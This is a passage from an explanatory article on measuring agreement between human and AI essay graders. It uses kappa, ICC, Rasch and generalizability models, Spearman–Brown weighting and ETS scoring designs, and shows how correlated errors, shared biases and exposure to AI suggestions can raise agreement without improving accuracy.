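The two researchers also found a kappa of 0.37 between the system and one lecturer but 0.02 between the system and the other. They attribute the difference to a lack of standardisation in human grading, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with an ICC of 0.88 between the lecturers. More likely, one lecturer was about 0.6 points stricter, which would have put more of that lecturer's marks in a different category from the system's.

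Newer models still spread their marks less widely than human markers do. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a Cambridge-led research project, compared marks from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with those that psychology students had received in ordinary examinations. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) gives the sample size as more than 750 essays. The spread of the AI marks was 0.47 to 0.82 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and university. The next table gives results for the three models combined.

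| University | Same degree class as the human mark | Quadratic weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 0.33 | 0.36 |

OpRaise reports that every model gave several points less than the human marker to essays the human had marked at 75, and several points more to essays the human had marked at 50. A second human would produce the same pattern. If two markers each average 62 and their marks correlate at 0.6, an essay that one of them gives 75 will get about 70 from the other, because a very high mark usually partly reflects that marker's own error. The narrower spread of the models' marks is better evidence of compression, since it doesn't depend on sorting essays by one person's mark.

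Compression also lowers agreement less here than OpRaise's emphasis on it suggests. Quadratic weighted kappa can't exceed the correlation between two sets of marks, and it was already close to the rank correlation at all three universities. Giving the AI marks the same average and spread as the human marks would therefore raise kappa by only about 0.03 to 0.08. Most of the disagreement came from the models ranking the essays differently from the humans.

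### Separating severity from inconsistency

Researchers in education have two older methods for separating harshness from erratic marking, which alpha can't do.

The many-facet Rasch model treats every mark as the result of a contest between the student's ability and everything that makes a high mark harder to get. In the version that Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, used, the log odds that a student gets mark k rather than the next mark down are

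ln( Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ ) = ability − rater severity − task difficulty − threshold for mark k

The model estimates all four quantities together, so a marker who happened to get weak essays doesn't look harsh just because of that. Severity is measured in logits, the units of log odds. Each extra logit of severity divides a student's odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring marks by 2.7. The panel's average severity is set to zero, so a marker's value depends on who else is on the panel.

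A fit statistic, calculated afterwards, measures a marker's inconsistency. It compares the squared gaps between the marker's actual marks and the model's predictions with the squared gaps expected from ordinary randomness. A value of 1 is normal. Jiao and colleagues treat marking with a value above 1.3 as erratic and marking with a value below 0.7 as suspiciously predictable.

They applied the model to 120 texts by American students of Chinese. Two certified examiners and ten older AI models had marked the texts from 0 to 6. The table shows six of these twelve raters.

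| Rater | Severity (logits) | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner 2 | −0.81 | 0.60 |
| Examiner 1 | −0.20 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.14 | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.22 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was about as severe as examiner 1, but its marking was erratic, so raising or lowering all its marks by the same amount wouldn't help much. OpenAI o1 was harsh but predictable. Gemini 2.0 was so harsh that a student's odds of getting the higher of two marks were nearly eight times better with examiner 2.

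Jiao and colleagues suggest that the examiners' low fit values may mean that they favoured the middle of the scale. The examiners are at least as likely to have been more careful than the average rater on this panel, since the statistic drops below 1 for anyone whose marks follow the common judgement unusually closely. The study had only 30 students, which is too few to tell which explanation is right. One examiner had trained the models with scored examples, which may have made the models' marks more like that examiner's.

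A grader's severity can differ between criteria. DeepSeek-V3 was lenient on whether students had completed the task (−0.30) and harsh on their use of language (0.54), although its overall marks were close to neutral. Severity can also differ between topics. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) estimated how much each rater's severity changed between teaching scenarios. The language model was the most lenient rater on both tasks, but on the second task its severity varied less between scenarios than the humans' did.

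*AI and human scoring for postgraduate writing* (Han and Zheng, 2026) compared a customised version of ChatGPT with four human raters on 97 assignments. Here too, the AI's scores were higher and more consistent than the human raters'.

Generalizability theory, the other method, doesn't estimate a severity for each marker. It divides the variation in marks among its sources and predicts how reliable an average would be with more markers or more tasks. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives a worked example, in which human ratings of language learners' responses had three components of variance:

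- 0.871 from real differences between responses
- 0.145 from differences in the raters' severity
- 0.391 from inconsistency, including raters' differing views of particular responses

When scores are used to rank the responses, the reliability of one rater is 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69, and that of three raters' average is 0.87. When scores are compared with a fixed pass mark, the values are 0.62 and 0.83. These two pairs of values are the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs, respectively. The theory's advantage is that it can include further sources of variation, such as the model, the prompt and the run.

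Researchers who add these sources must decide what they want to generalise to. If a school will always use the same three models, differences between those models and others don't matter. If it might switch models, those differences count as error, and reliability is lower. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* warns that the higher reliability figure, calculated for a fixed set of models, describes only what that panel of models judges.

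*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared a group of human raters with a group of AI raters. With two writing tasks and two raters, reliability was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the AI raters. The AI raters' error variance, relative to the real differences between students, was therefore about 1.7 times that of the humans.

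### Whether rescaling restores agreement

If an AI grader is merely too generous or too cautious, a school can use some human-marked essays to convert the grader's marks to the human scale. Kim and colleagues tested this in each course by fitting a straight line from the model's total scores to the instructors' average on 70 per cent of the responses, then applying it to the remaining 30 per cent.

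| On the held-out responses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ICC with the instructors' average | 0.774 | 0.782 |
| Correlation with the instructors' average | 0.799 | 0.806 |
| Average error, out of 15 points | 1.62 | 1.22 |
| Same side of a 9-point pass mark | 88% | 90% |
| Same side of a 12-point pass mark | 68% | 76% |

After the conversion, the average error fell by a quarter, but agreement hardly changed. The published figures imply that this grader's original scores were about 1.3 times as spread out as the instructors' average, the opposite of range compression. A line fitted to minimise error pulls uncertain scores towards the middle and leaves them with only r times the human spread, where r is the correlation. The converted scores were therefore not spread out enough. With r = 0.806, Lin's formula gives an agreement of 0.79 for them, close to the ICC that Kim and colleagues observed.

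Matching the spread of the human marks exactly, instead of minimising error, would raise the ICC to the level of the correlation, about 0.81, but would also slightly increase the typical error. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) takes this approach. It combines a model's scores on several criteria into one score, fitted to human-marked examples, and then gives each essay the human mark at the same percentile. This allows the best essays to get top marks, which a line fitted to minimise error tends to prevent.

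Neither conversion can raise agreement above the correlation, because shifting and stretching one grader's marks doesn't change the order of the essays. In Kim and colleagues' data, a perfect match in average and spread would raise the three-rater panel's agreement from 0.76 to about 0.78, which is below the 0.82 between the instructors.

Rangel and Davalos overcame this limit by averaging three models and adding essay length to the conversion. With only 25 human-marked essays, this gave a kappa of 0.72. Length alone predicted the human marks better than any of the models did, so the gain may come more from capturing what human markers reward than from assessing the essays better.

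A conversion would help more with a grader as generous as the one in the Greek study, because it would remove the three-point gap. But the conversion has to be based on the same kind of work it will be applied to. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the model was 0.44 points too generous in a course on writing prompts for AI systems and 0.50 points too harsh in one on Photoshop. The overall error across all three courses was only −0.10, so an overall check would have found almost nothing to correct. Applying the correction from the prompt-writing course to the Photoshop course would have nearly doubled the error there.

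## When a panel that agrees less gives a better average score

Many schools report only the average of their markers' scores, and averaging cancels part of each marker's error. Adding an AI grader can therefore make the average more accurate even if the AI agrees with the teachers less than they agree with one another.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average from the number of raters, k, and the mean correlation between pairs of them, r̄. Suppose a second panel just like the first scores the same essays, and every rater's scores have a variance of 1. Each panel's total then has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r̄. The covariance between the two totals is k²r̄, because each of the k raters on one panel forms a pair with each of the k raters on the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two totals, which is also the correlation between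 the two averages:

reliability of the average = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

Three teachers who correlate at 0.50 have an average with a reliability of 0.75. A fourth teacher like them would raise it to 0.80.

If an AI grader correlates at r with each of m humans, who correlate with one another at ρ, the mean correlation in the augmented panel is

r̄′ = ((m − 1)ρ + 2r) / (m + 1)

Putting r̄′ and k = m + 1 into the Spearman–Brown formula, and setting the result equal to the humans' own reliability, gives the break-even point:

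r = (ρ/2) × (m + 1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (m + 1 − ρ)

If three humans correlate with one another at 0.50, adding a grader that correlates with each of them at between 0.36 and 0.50 lowers the panel's mean correlation but raises the reliability of its average score.

| AI grader's correlation with each human | Mean correlation | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| No AI grader | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
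| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The number of humans hardly affects the break-even point, which is 0.35 for two humans and 0.37 for ten. How closely they agree matters much more. With three humans, it is 0.19 if they correlate at 0.30 and 0.84 if they correlate at 0.90. When humans agree poorly, their average still contains a lot of error, and even a mediocre extra grader cancels some of it. As their agreement rises, there is less error left to cancel, and a weaker grader mostly adds error of its own.

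The formula assumes that all raters' scores are equally spread out. If they aren't, the rater with the widest spread has the most influence on the average, even if the school gives every rater equal weight. Adding a grader that gives every essay the same mark lowers the alpha of three teachers from 0.50 to 0.33 but doesn't change the order of the average marks.

Range compression can therefore be useful in a weak grader. The Spearman–Brown formula can't show this, but the earlier model of a shared signal plus individual errors can. In that model, the signal share of an average score is its squared correlation with the signal. When raters have equal spreads and all correlate equally with one another, the signal share equals the reliability of their average, so it is 0.75 for the three teachers. Adding a grader that correlates with them at only 0.30 and has half their spread raises the signal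 share slightly, to 0.76. Stretching the grader's scores to the teachers' spread would leave alpha at 0.40 but lower the signal share to 0.74.

### Two students, two models and 40 news reports

In one study, the human graders agreed so closely that adding a fairly good AI grader would have made their average slightly worse. In *Applying language models for suicide prevention* (Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues, 2025), two psychology students scored 40 Israeli newspaper articles about suicide on 13 yes-or-no criteria from the World Health Organization's guidelines for responsible reporting. ChatGPT-4 and Claude Opus, both now old, scored the same articles.

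The ICC between the two students was 0.92, and ChatGPT-4's ICCs with them were 0.81 and 0.87. If these were correlations between single raters, adding ChatGPT-4 would lower the reliability of the average score from 0.96 to 0.95.

But the reported ICCs probably describe the average of the raters' scores rather than a single rater's. The study doesn't name the form of ICC, but its confidence intervals for ChatGPT-4 match those expected for an average of two raters. For example, an ICC of 0.81 from 40 articles should have an interval of about 0.64 to 0.90 if it describes an average and 0.67 to 0.90 if it describes a single rater. Elyoseph and colleagues report 0.64 to 0.90. If so, the 0.92 is already the reliability of the students' average.

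Dividing the ICC for the average of two raters by 2 minus that ICC gives the ICC for a single rater. The result is 0.85 for the two students, and 0.68 and 0.77 for ChatGPT-4 paired with each of them. Adding ChatGPT-4 would lower the reliability of the average from 0.92 to 0.91, because its mean correlation with the students is 0.73, just below the 0.76 needed to keep the reliability at 0.92. With only 40 articles, a change that small could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus agreed with the students less than ChatGPT-4 did, and it scored the articles about 0.8 points lower than the students did. Adding Claude Opus instead of ChatGPT-4 would lower the reliability to 0.87.

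### How much weight to give the AI grader

ChatGPT-4 lowers the reliability of this average only because its scores count as much as a student's. If its scores had a third of the weight of a student's, including them would raise the average's signal share from 0.92 to 0.93.

That weight gives the highest signal share. When the scores have equal spreads, the best weight for an AI grader, as a multiple of one human's, is

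weight = r(1 − ρ) / (ρ − r²)

The table applies this to three teachers who correlate at 0.50, whose own average has a signal share of 0.75.

| AI grader's correlation with each teacher | Signal share, equal weights | Best weight (one teacher = 1) | Signal share, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
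| 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.75 |

A useless grader makes the panel's average score worse if every grader has equal weight. With the best weights, no grader can make the average worse, and a useless one gets a weight of zero.

A school has to estimate these weights from a sample, but moderate mistakes lower the signal share only slightly. If the school overestimates a useless grader's correlation as 0.20 and gives that grader a weight of 0.22, the signal share falls from 0.750 to 0.744.

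The sample needs two human marks for each essay. With only one, the school can't tell whether a low correlation comes from the AI grader's errors or the teacher's. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions exam and the TOEFL English test, describes an invented writing test with about 10,000 candidates a month, who write two essays each. A random 5 per cent of the essays get a second human rating for quality control. At that scale, the school would have about 1,000 double-marked essays a month from which to estimate weights.

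The best linear predictor is the weighted combination of scores that comes closest to a student's true score. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) discusses it as a way to combine human and machine scores. The "true score" here is normally the average score that an unlimited number of human raters would give. The best weights therefore bring the average closer to human opinion, including any mistakes that all the humans make.

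Weighting every rater equally can give AI raters too large a share of the score. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* estimated the reliability of combinations of human and AI raters for texts by 30 American students of Chinese. For emails, one human and two AI raters gave a less reliable score than one human and one AI rater. Adding the second AI rater had increased the AI share of the score from a half to two-thirds. Averaging the two AI raters and giving that average half the weight would very probably have avoided the loss. One human and two AI raters still gave a more reliable score than three AI raters, for both emails and stories.

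### When raters are not interchangeable

The Spearman–Brown formula uses only the mean correlation, so it doesn't show which raters disagree. Suppose three teachers correlate at 0.90 and a fourth grader marks at random. The mean correlation is 0.45, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.77, the same as for four interchangeable raters who correlate at 0.45. But the first panel's average has a signal share of 0.86, and removing the random grader would raise it to 0.96. Removing any of the four interchangeable raters would make their average worse.

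A second problem is that the formula predicts how well the panel's average would match that of another panel like it, and a school with one AI grader has no such second panel. To check the marks, it would probably bring in three new teachers and run the same AI grader again. Suppose the teachers correlate at 0.50, and the AI grader always gives an essay the same mark but bases it on something unrelated to quality. The averages of the two panels would then correlate at 0.79, higher than the 0.75 for teachers alone, but the signal share would be only 0.64. The marks would be easier to reproduce because the same irrelevant judgement entered both averages.

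According to ETS, if a testing programme assigns human raters to responses at random, differences between two raters' scores can be related to the students' characteristics only by chance. But a machine's scores can also differ from a human's systematically, in ways that may be related to who the student is or how the student writes.

This matters most when a student answers several questions. Suppose a human rater's error on one answer has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If a student answers nine questions and a different rater scores each answer, the error in the student's average has a standard deviation of only 0.2. A machine that takes 0.3 points off every answer because of the student's style takes 0.3 points off the average, however many answers there are.

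ETS found a systematic difference of this kind in e-rater, its essay-scoring program, which gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters did. ETS had trained e-rater on essays by people, and people who use language well usually write well overall. AI-generated essays used language well even when their arguments were limited. Averaging e-rater's score equally with one human rater's would leave half of the excess in the student's score.

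A better test than the formula is to leave one human out and see whether adding the AI grader brings the average closer to that person's scores. Casabianca and colleagues did this on three exams with GPT-4, now an old model. They compared one human's score with a second human's, then averaged the first human's score equally with GPT-4's and compared that average with the second human's score.

| Exam | First human alone | First human and GPT-4 |
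|---|---|---|
| Praxis, for future teachers | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GRE | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TOEFL | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Adding GPT-4 to the GRE panel left the average score about as reliable as before, even though GPT-4 agreed with the humans clearly less well than they agreed with each other. If the scores had equal spreads, GPT-4 must have correlated with each human at about 0.81. On Praxis, the same calculation gives about 0.46, far too low to improve the average of humans who agree at 0.94.

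The gain on TOEFL is probably too large to be explained by GPT-4 alone. If the two humans were equally reliable, even a perfect measure of what their scores have in common would correlate with the second human's scores at only 0.84, so GPT-4's contribution would have to be almost perfect to produce this gain. More likely, the second human was more reliable than the first, or the average did better by chance.

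### A check on the human or a part of the score

ETS has combined e-rater with human raters in two ways. In check scoring, a human scores the essay and e-rater's score is used only to check it. The human's score stands unless the two are far apart, in which case another human reads the essay. In contributory scoring, e-rater's score is part of the student's score.

At first, ETS used check scoring for the GRE. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) compared six ways of computing the score on six samples of essays and argued for replacing check scoring with contributory scoring.

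The table compares the designs by the signal share of the final score, for a machine as good as a human (r = 0.70) and for a weak one (r = 0.45). The calculation assumes that two humans' scores correlate at 0.70 and that all scores have the same average and spread and follow a normal distribution. It also assumes that a second human reads the essay if the first human's score and the machine's differ by more than one standard deviation.

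| Design | Good machine | Weak machine |
|---|---|---|
| One human, no machine | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Check scoring | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Average of human and machine | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Average of human and machine, but of two humans if the first two scores are far apart | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Two humans for every essay | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A good AI grader improves scores more when its score is averaged with the human grader's than when it is used only as a check. A check affects the score only for the 20 per cent of essays that go to a second human, while averaging reduces the error in every score and requires no second reading.

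A weak machine lowers the quality of a simple average, but in check scoring it mainly costs money. It sends 34 per cent of essays to a second human instead of 20 per cent, and those extra readings improve the score even when the machine's error triggered them. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) tested how a faulty machine affects check scoring by biasing e-rater as if ETS had trained it on weaker students. The need for extra human readings rose by 5 to 8 per cent.

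The mixed design in the fourth row is a good compromise if a programme isn't sure how good its machine is. But with a good machine, it does slightly worse than a plain average because it discards the machine's score on the essays where the human is most likely to have made a large error. Averaging all three scores on those essays would raise the signal share from 0.81 to 0.83.

Neither form of second reading helps if the machine and the first human make the same mistake, since their scores then agree.

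### How much worse a machine may be

Before a testing programme uses a machine's scores, it needs a rule for how much less the machine may agree with humans than humans agree with each other. The best-known rule comes from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. Under it, the machine's correlation with human scores should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the correlation between two humans. The same limits apply to quadratic weighted kappa.

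The rule allows adding a machine that lowers agreement, and the break-even point shows when this is reasonable. The next table covers an equal-weight average of one human and one machine whose scores have the same spread.

| Correlation between two humans | Lowest the rule accepts | Lowest that improves on one human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

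If the human graders' scores correlate at less than about 0.88, any machine that passes the rule improves the average score, but above that level a machine can pass and still make the average worse. A fixed tolerance of 0.10 is therefore too generous for tasks that humans score most consistently.

The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ETS's scoring engines with two human raters on 1,914 writing responses and 1,521 speaking responses. The engines' scores correlated with the humans' average at 0.86 for writing and 0.89 for speaking. The two humans' scores correlated with each other at 0.85 for writing and 0.96 for speaking.

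The machine seems to grade writing slightly better than a human does, but comparing the machine with the humans' average favours the machine. After correcting for this, its correlation with a single human is about 0.83 for writing and 0.88 for speaking, and both values pass Williamson and colleagues' rule. If the published figures describe single responses, averaging the machine equally with one human would raise the signal share from 0.85 to 0.91 for writing but lower it from 0.96 to 0.94 for speaking.

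### Current practice

TOEFL no longer seems to average a human and a machine score for every response. According to the blog TOEFL Resources, a human and a machine used to score each one. Manna and colleagues write that, for the version of the test that began in January 2026, humans step in when the scoring engine has low confidence or difficulty, and regularly review a random sample. Sabancı University's page *2026 TOEFL iBT* reports that ETS told the university that not every response will necessarily get a human review.

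This reverses check scoring, in which the human scored the essay and the machine looked for problems. Now the machine does most of the scoring and humans handle the difficult cases. When no human reads a response, averaging can't correct the machine's errors. By the same calculation as before, the machine alone would have a signal share of about 0.80 for writing and 0.81 for speaking, lower than a single human's on both. A student's total combines several responses, which reduces random error but not any consistent preference the machine has for a certain style.

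GRE scoring is less transparent. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* says that e-rater scores each essay, but not how its score is combined with the human's. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide from a test-preparation company, describes the mixed design, in which the final score is the average of the human and e-rater scores if they agree closely, and otherwise the average of two humans' scores. The guide refers to two essays, so it describes the exam before September 2023, when the GRE changed to a single essay, according to ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025).

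Scoring only one essay per student may limit reliability more than any choice about the AI grader. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how consistently raters score a particular essay, not how well the student would do on another topic. In the study of American students of Chinese, one human rater and one email gave a reliability of 0.53. The study's variance components imply that unlimited human raters for that email would raise reliability only to 0.63, while a second email scored by the same rater would raise it to 0.67.

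## When agreement rises without better judgement

A school that adds several AI graders to a panel, or lets its teachers see an AI grader's marks before giving their own, can get a higher agreement coefficient but worse marks. The same can happen if the teachers and the grader both reward something irrelevant, such as length. An upper limit on alpha would flag some of these increases, but it wouldn't show what caused them.

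### Adding the same grader twice

As calculated earlier, if three teachers correlate with one another at 0.50, adding an AI grader that correlates with each of them at 0.30 lowers the panel's mean correlation to 0.40. Adding an identical copy of the grader then raises the mean, because the two copies correlate with each other at 1.00. In the next table, the signal share is again the squared correlation between the panel's average score and the signal the teachers have in common.

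| Copies of the AI grader | Mean correlation | Reliability by Spearman–Brown | Signal share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

With four copies of the AI grader, the panel looks more consistent than the teachers did alone, but its average has lost a third of its signal share. The copies make up four-sevenths of that average, and six of the panel's 21 pairs of graders are two copies that agree perfectly.

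Real models aren't exact copies, but they can be similar enough to have this effect. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), seven raters judged 90 research questions in astronomy. They read abstracts of later papers and decided whether astronomers had since answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or ignored it. The two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, had a kappa of only 0.17. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.60, although they come from different companies.

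Both models had a kappa of 0.21 with the professional team and 0.02 with the non-expert. Adding either model to the two humans would therefore lower the average pairwise kappa from 0.17 to 0.13. Adding both would raise it to just over 0.20, but only because the models agreed with each other.

Mao warns that using agreement between models to certify an AI grader would have overstated its reliability threefold. The warning is fair, but the agreement of 0.17 between the two humans is also a poor estimate of how well experts agree, because one of them wasn't an expert and agreed poorly with every other rater.

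Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, reached a kappa of 0.71 with each other. Mao suggests that they shared a cautious default, since both hardly ever chose "answered". Kappa already corrects for chance agreement, so a shared default can't fully explain the score. The models must also have agreed on which questions got which of the other three labels, though choosing among three labels is easier than choosing among four.

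Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. Nine models, most of them now old, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The models' errors correlated with one another at 0.39 on average. A formula from survey sampling, due to Kish, converts this into a number of independent votes:

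effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with φ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same φ could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the pairs, and 9.1 per cent of those labels were wrong. Kohli calculates that nine independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

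The Kish formula has the same denominator as the Spearman–Brown formula, but it uses the correlation between errors instead of the correlation between scores. The nine models had an alpha of 0.55, so the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of about 0.92 for their combined judgement. At that reliability, another panel of similar models would probably give much the same labels. But the majority vote was right on only 72.0 per cent of the pairs, about the same as the best single model (71.8 per cent).

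Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because at least 80 per cent of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. But even on those 179, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

### Letting people see the machine's answer

Human raters can also agree more when they all see the same machine output. In *Artificial Intelligence‐Augmented Morphometric Reporting for Standardized Facial Aesthetic Treatment Planning* (Karakoyun, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), six dermatologists planned cosmetic injections for 76 photographed faces. At least three weeks later they planned them again, this time with a report of each face's computer-measured asymmetries. The ICC for a single rater rose from 0.62 to 0.88. Among the three residents, who had the least experience, it rose from 0.46 to 0.84.

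The second ICC comes from six dermatologists who had all read the same report, so it doesn't measure how well dermatologists agree when they work independently. They changed their plans in 71.1 per cent of cases, but changing the botulinum toxin dose by one unit in one of six facial areas was enough to count. No group repeated the task without the reports, so it is unclear how many of these changes would have happened anyway. The study also had no correct plan to compare the results with, and Karakoyun and colleagues accept that better agreement doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy.

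They also argue that the reports may have removed unhelpful variation, because they described real anatomy. If two doctors disagree only because one overlooked a low eyebrow, showing both of them the measurement should bring them closer to the right plan as well as to agreement.

A simple calculation shows why the increase in agreement doesn't prove that judgement has improved. Suppose each of the three teachers from the first example moves their mark halfway towards an AI grader's mark. The table shows the results for a useless grader, a weak one and a good one.

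| AI grader's correlation with each unaided teacher | Correlation between teachers | Signal share of their average |
|---|---|---|
| No grader shown | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

All three graders raise the teachers' agreement by a similar amount, but only the good one improves their average mark. Teachers would probably notice a grader marking at random and stop following it, but a weak grader that gives plausible marks is harder to spot.

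*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on how strongly people follow such suggestions. The experiment involved 350 crowdworkers and was preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses were recorded in advance. In the main part, people labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt without help, and other groups of five saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

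| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28 to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

(The F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that the majority confirmed with the share of the majority's labels that the model found.)

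People followed the suggestions whether or not the interface labelled them as AI-generated. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" rose from the least common of three personal motives for getting vaccinated to a tie for second.

Because separate groups labelled the same excerpts without help, the experiment shows that the suggestions caused these changes, but not whether the new labels were better. Someone with 20 themes to consider could overlook one, and a suggestion might be a useful reminder. But people may also have accepted plausible labels that they would have rejected after thinking for themselves. Either way, 0.79 isn't a fair measure of GPT-4's performance, because GPT-4 helped shape the labels used to test it. Including some deliberately wrong suggestions would help separate the two explanations, because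 people who only needed a reminder would reject them.

Radiology studies can measure accuracy as well as agreement when they have an independent diagnosis for each patient. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians looked for hip fractures in children. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.49 to 0.61 when they used the same AI as a reference. The AI also removed real errors by the three less experienced clinicians. The probability that they rated a fractured hip as more suspicious than an intact one rose from 0.735 to 0.818.

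But radiologists can also be right to disagree with the AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which covered children with brittle bones, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI assistance. In 86 cases, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76 of them. These figures don't show that the AI was usually wrong, because they exclude the cases where most radiologists agreed with it. But if the radiologists had deferred to the AI in those 86 cases, they would have agreed with it more often and been less accurate.

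Seeing an AI's output doesn't always raise agreement. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* reports a kappa of 0.584 between radiologists without AI and 0.573 with it. Each radiologist's scores with and without the AI matched almost perfectly, at a kappa of 0.965 or more, so the AI had little influence on their scores.

### Mistakes that every rater makes

Raters can share a mistake even if they never see one another's scores. Suppose 40 per cent of the variance in a teacher's marks comes from the essay's quality, 10 per cent from its length and 50 per cent from the teacher's own error. If length is unrelated to quality, the marks of any two such teachers correlate at 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50.

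If teachers ignored length, and half the variance in their marks came from quality and half from error, their marks would also correlate at 0.50. The two groups could produce the same table of marks. Alpha, kappa and the ICC are calculated only from that table, so they can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length.

Alpha can even be higher when the added grader shares the teachers' preference than when it doesn't. The next table compares different graders added to three teachers who reward length in this way. None of the added graders makes random errors, and their scores all have the same average and spread as the teachers' scores. The last column shows how much of the variance in the panel's average score comes from quality.

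| AI grader added | Correlation with each teacher | Alpha | Share of the average due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Measures only quality | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Half quality, half length | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| One-third quality, two-thirds length | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

A grader that gives equal weight to length and quality raises alpha more than a perfect judge of quality does. A grader that gives most of its weight to length raises alpha almost as much as the perfect judge, but it makes the panel's average score a worse measure of quality.

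Bringing in different people helps only if they don't share the preference. The crowdworkers in Narayanan's comparison agreed well with one another, and their scores looked odd only when compared with the experts' scores. If the experts had shared the crowdworkers' habits, the scores would not have revealed those habits.

Graders can also agree because they are all too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the final message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply to each. A safe reply would recognise that information was missing, for example by asking for it. The same four models then judged all 200 replies, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65.

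Two independent clinicians also judged 50 of the replies without knowing the models' decisions. One clinician accepted 52 per cent and the other 70 per cent, while the models accepted between 66 and 84 per cent. All four models accepted 31 of the replies, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. The models' kappa does not reflect these rejections, because it measures only the models' agreement with each other, not whether their decisions were correct.

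The evidence of leniency is much weaker when the other clinician is the reference, since only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than that person. The kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47, so some of the gap between the models and the stricter clinician may reflect different standards rather than model error.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) also found higher agreement between models than between people. GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, and three other models then scored how thoroughly it had covered each step of the court's reasoning. Agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. Each model's scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that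 the models were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

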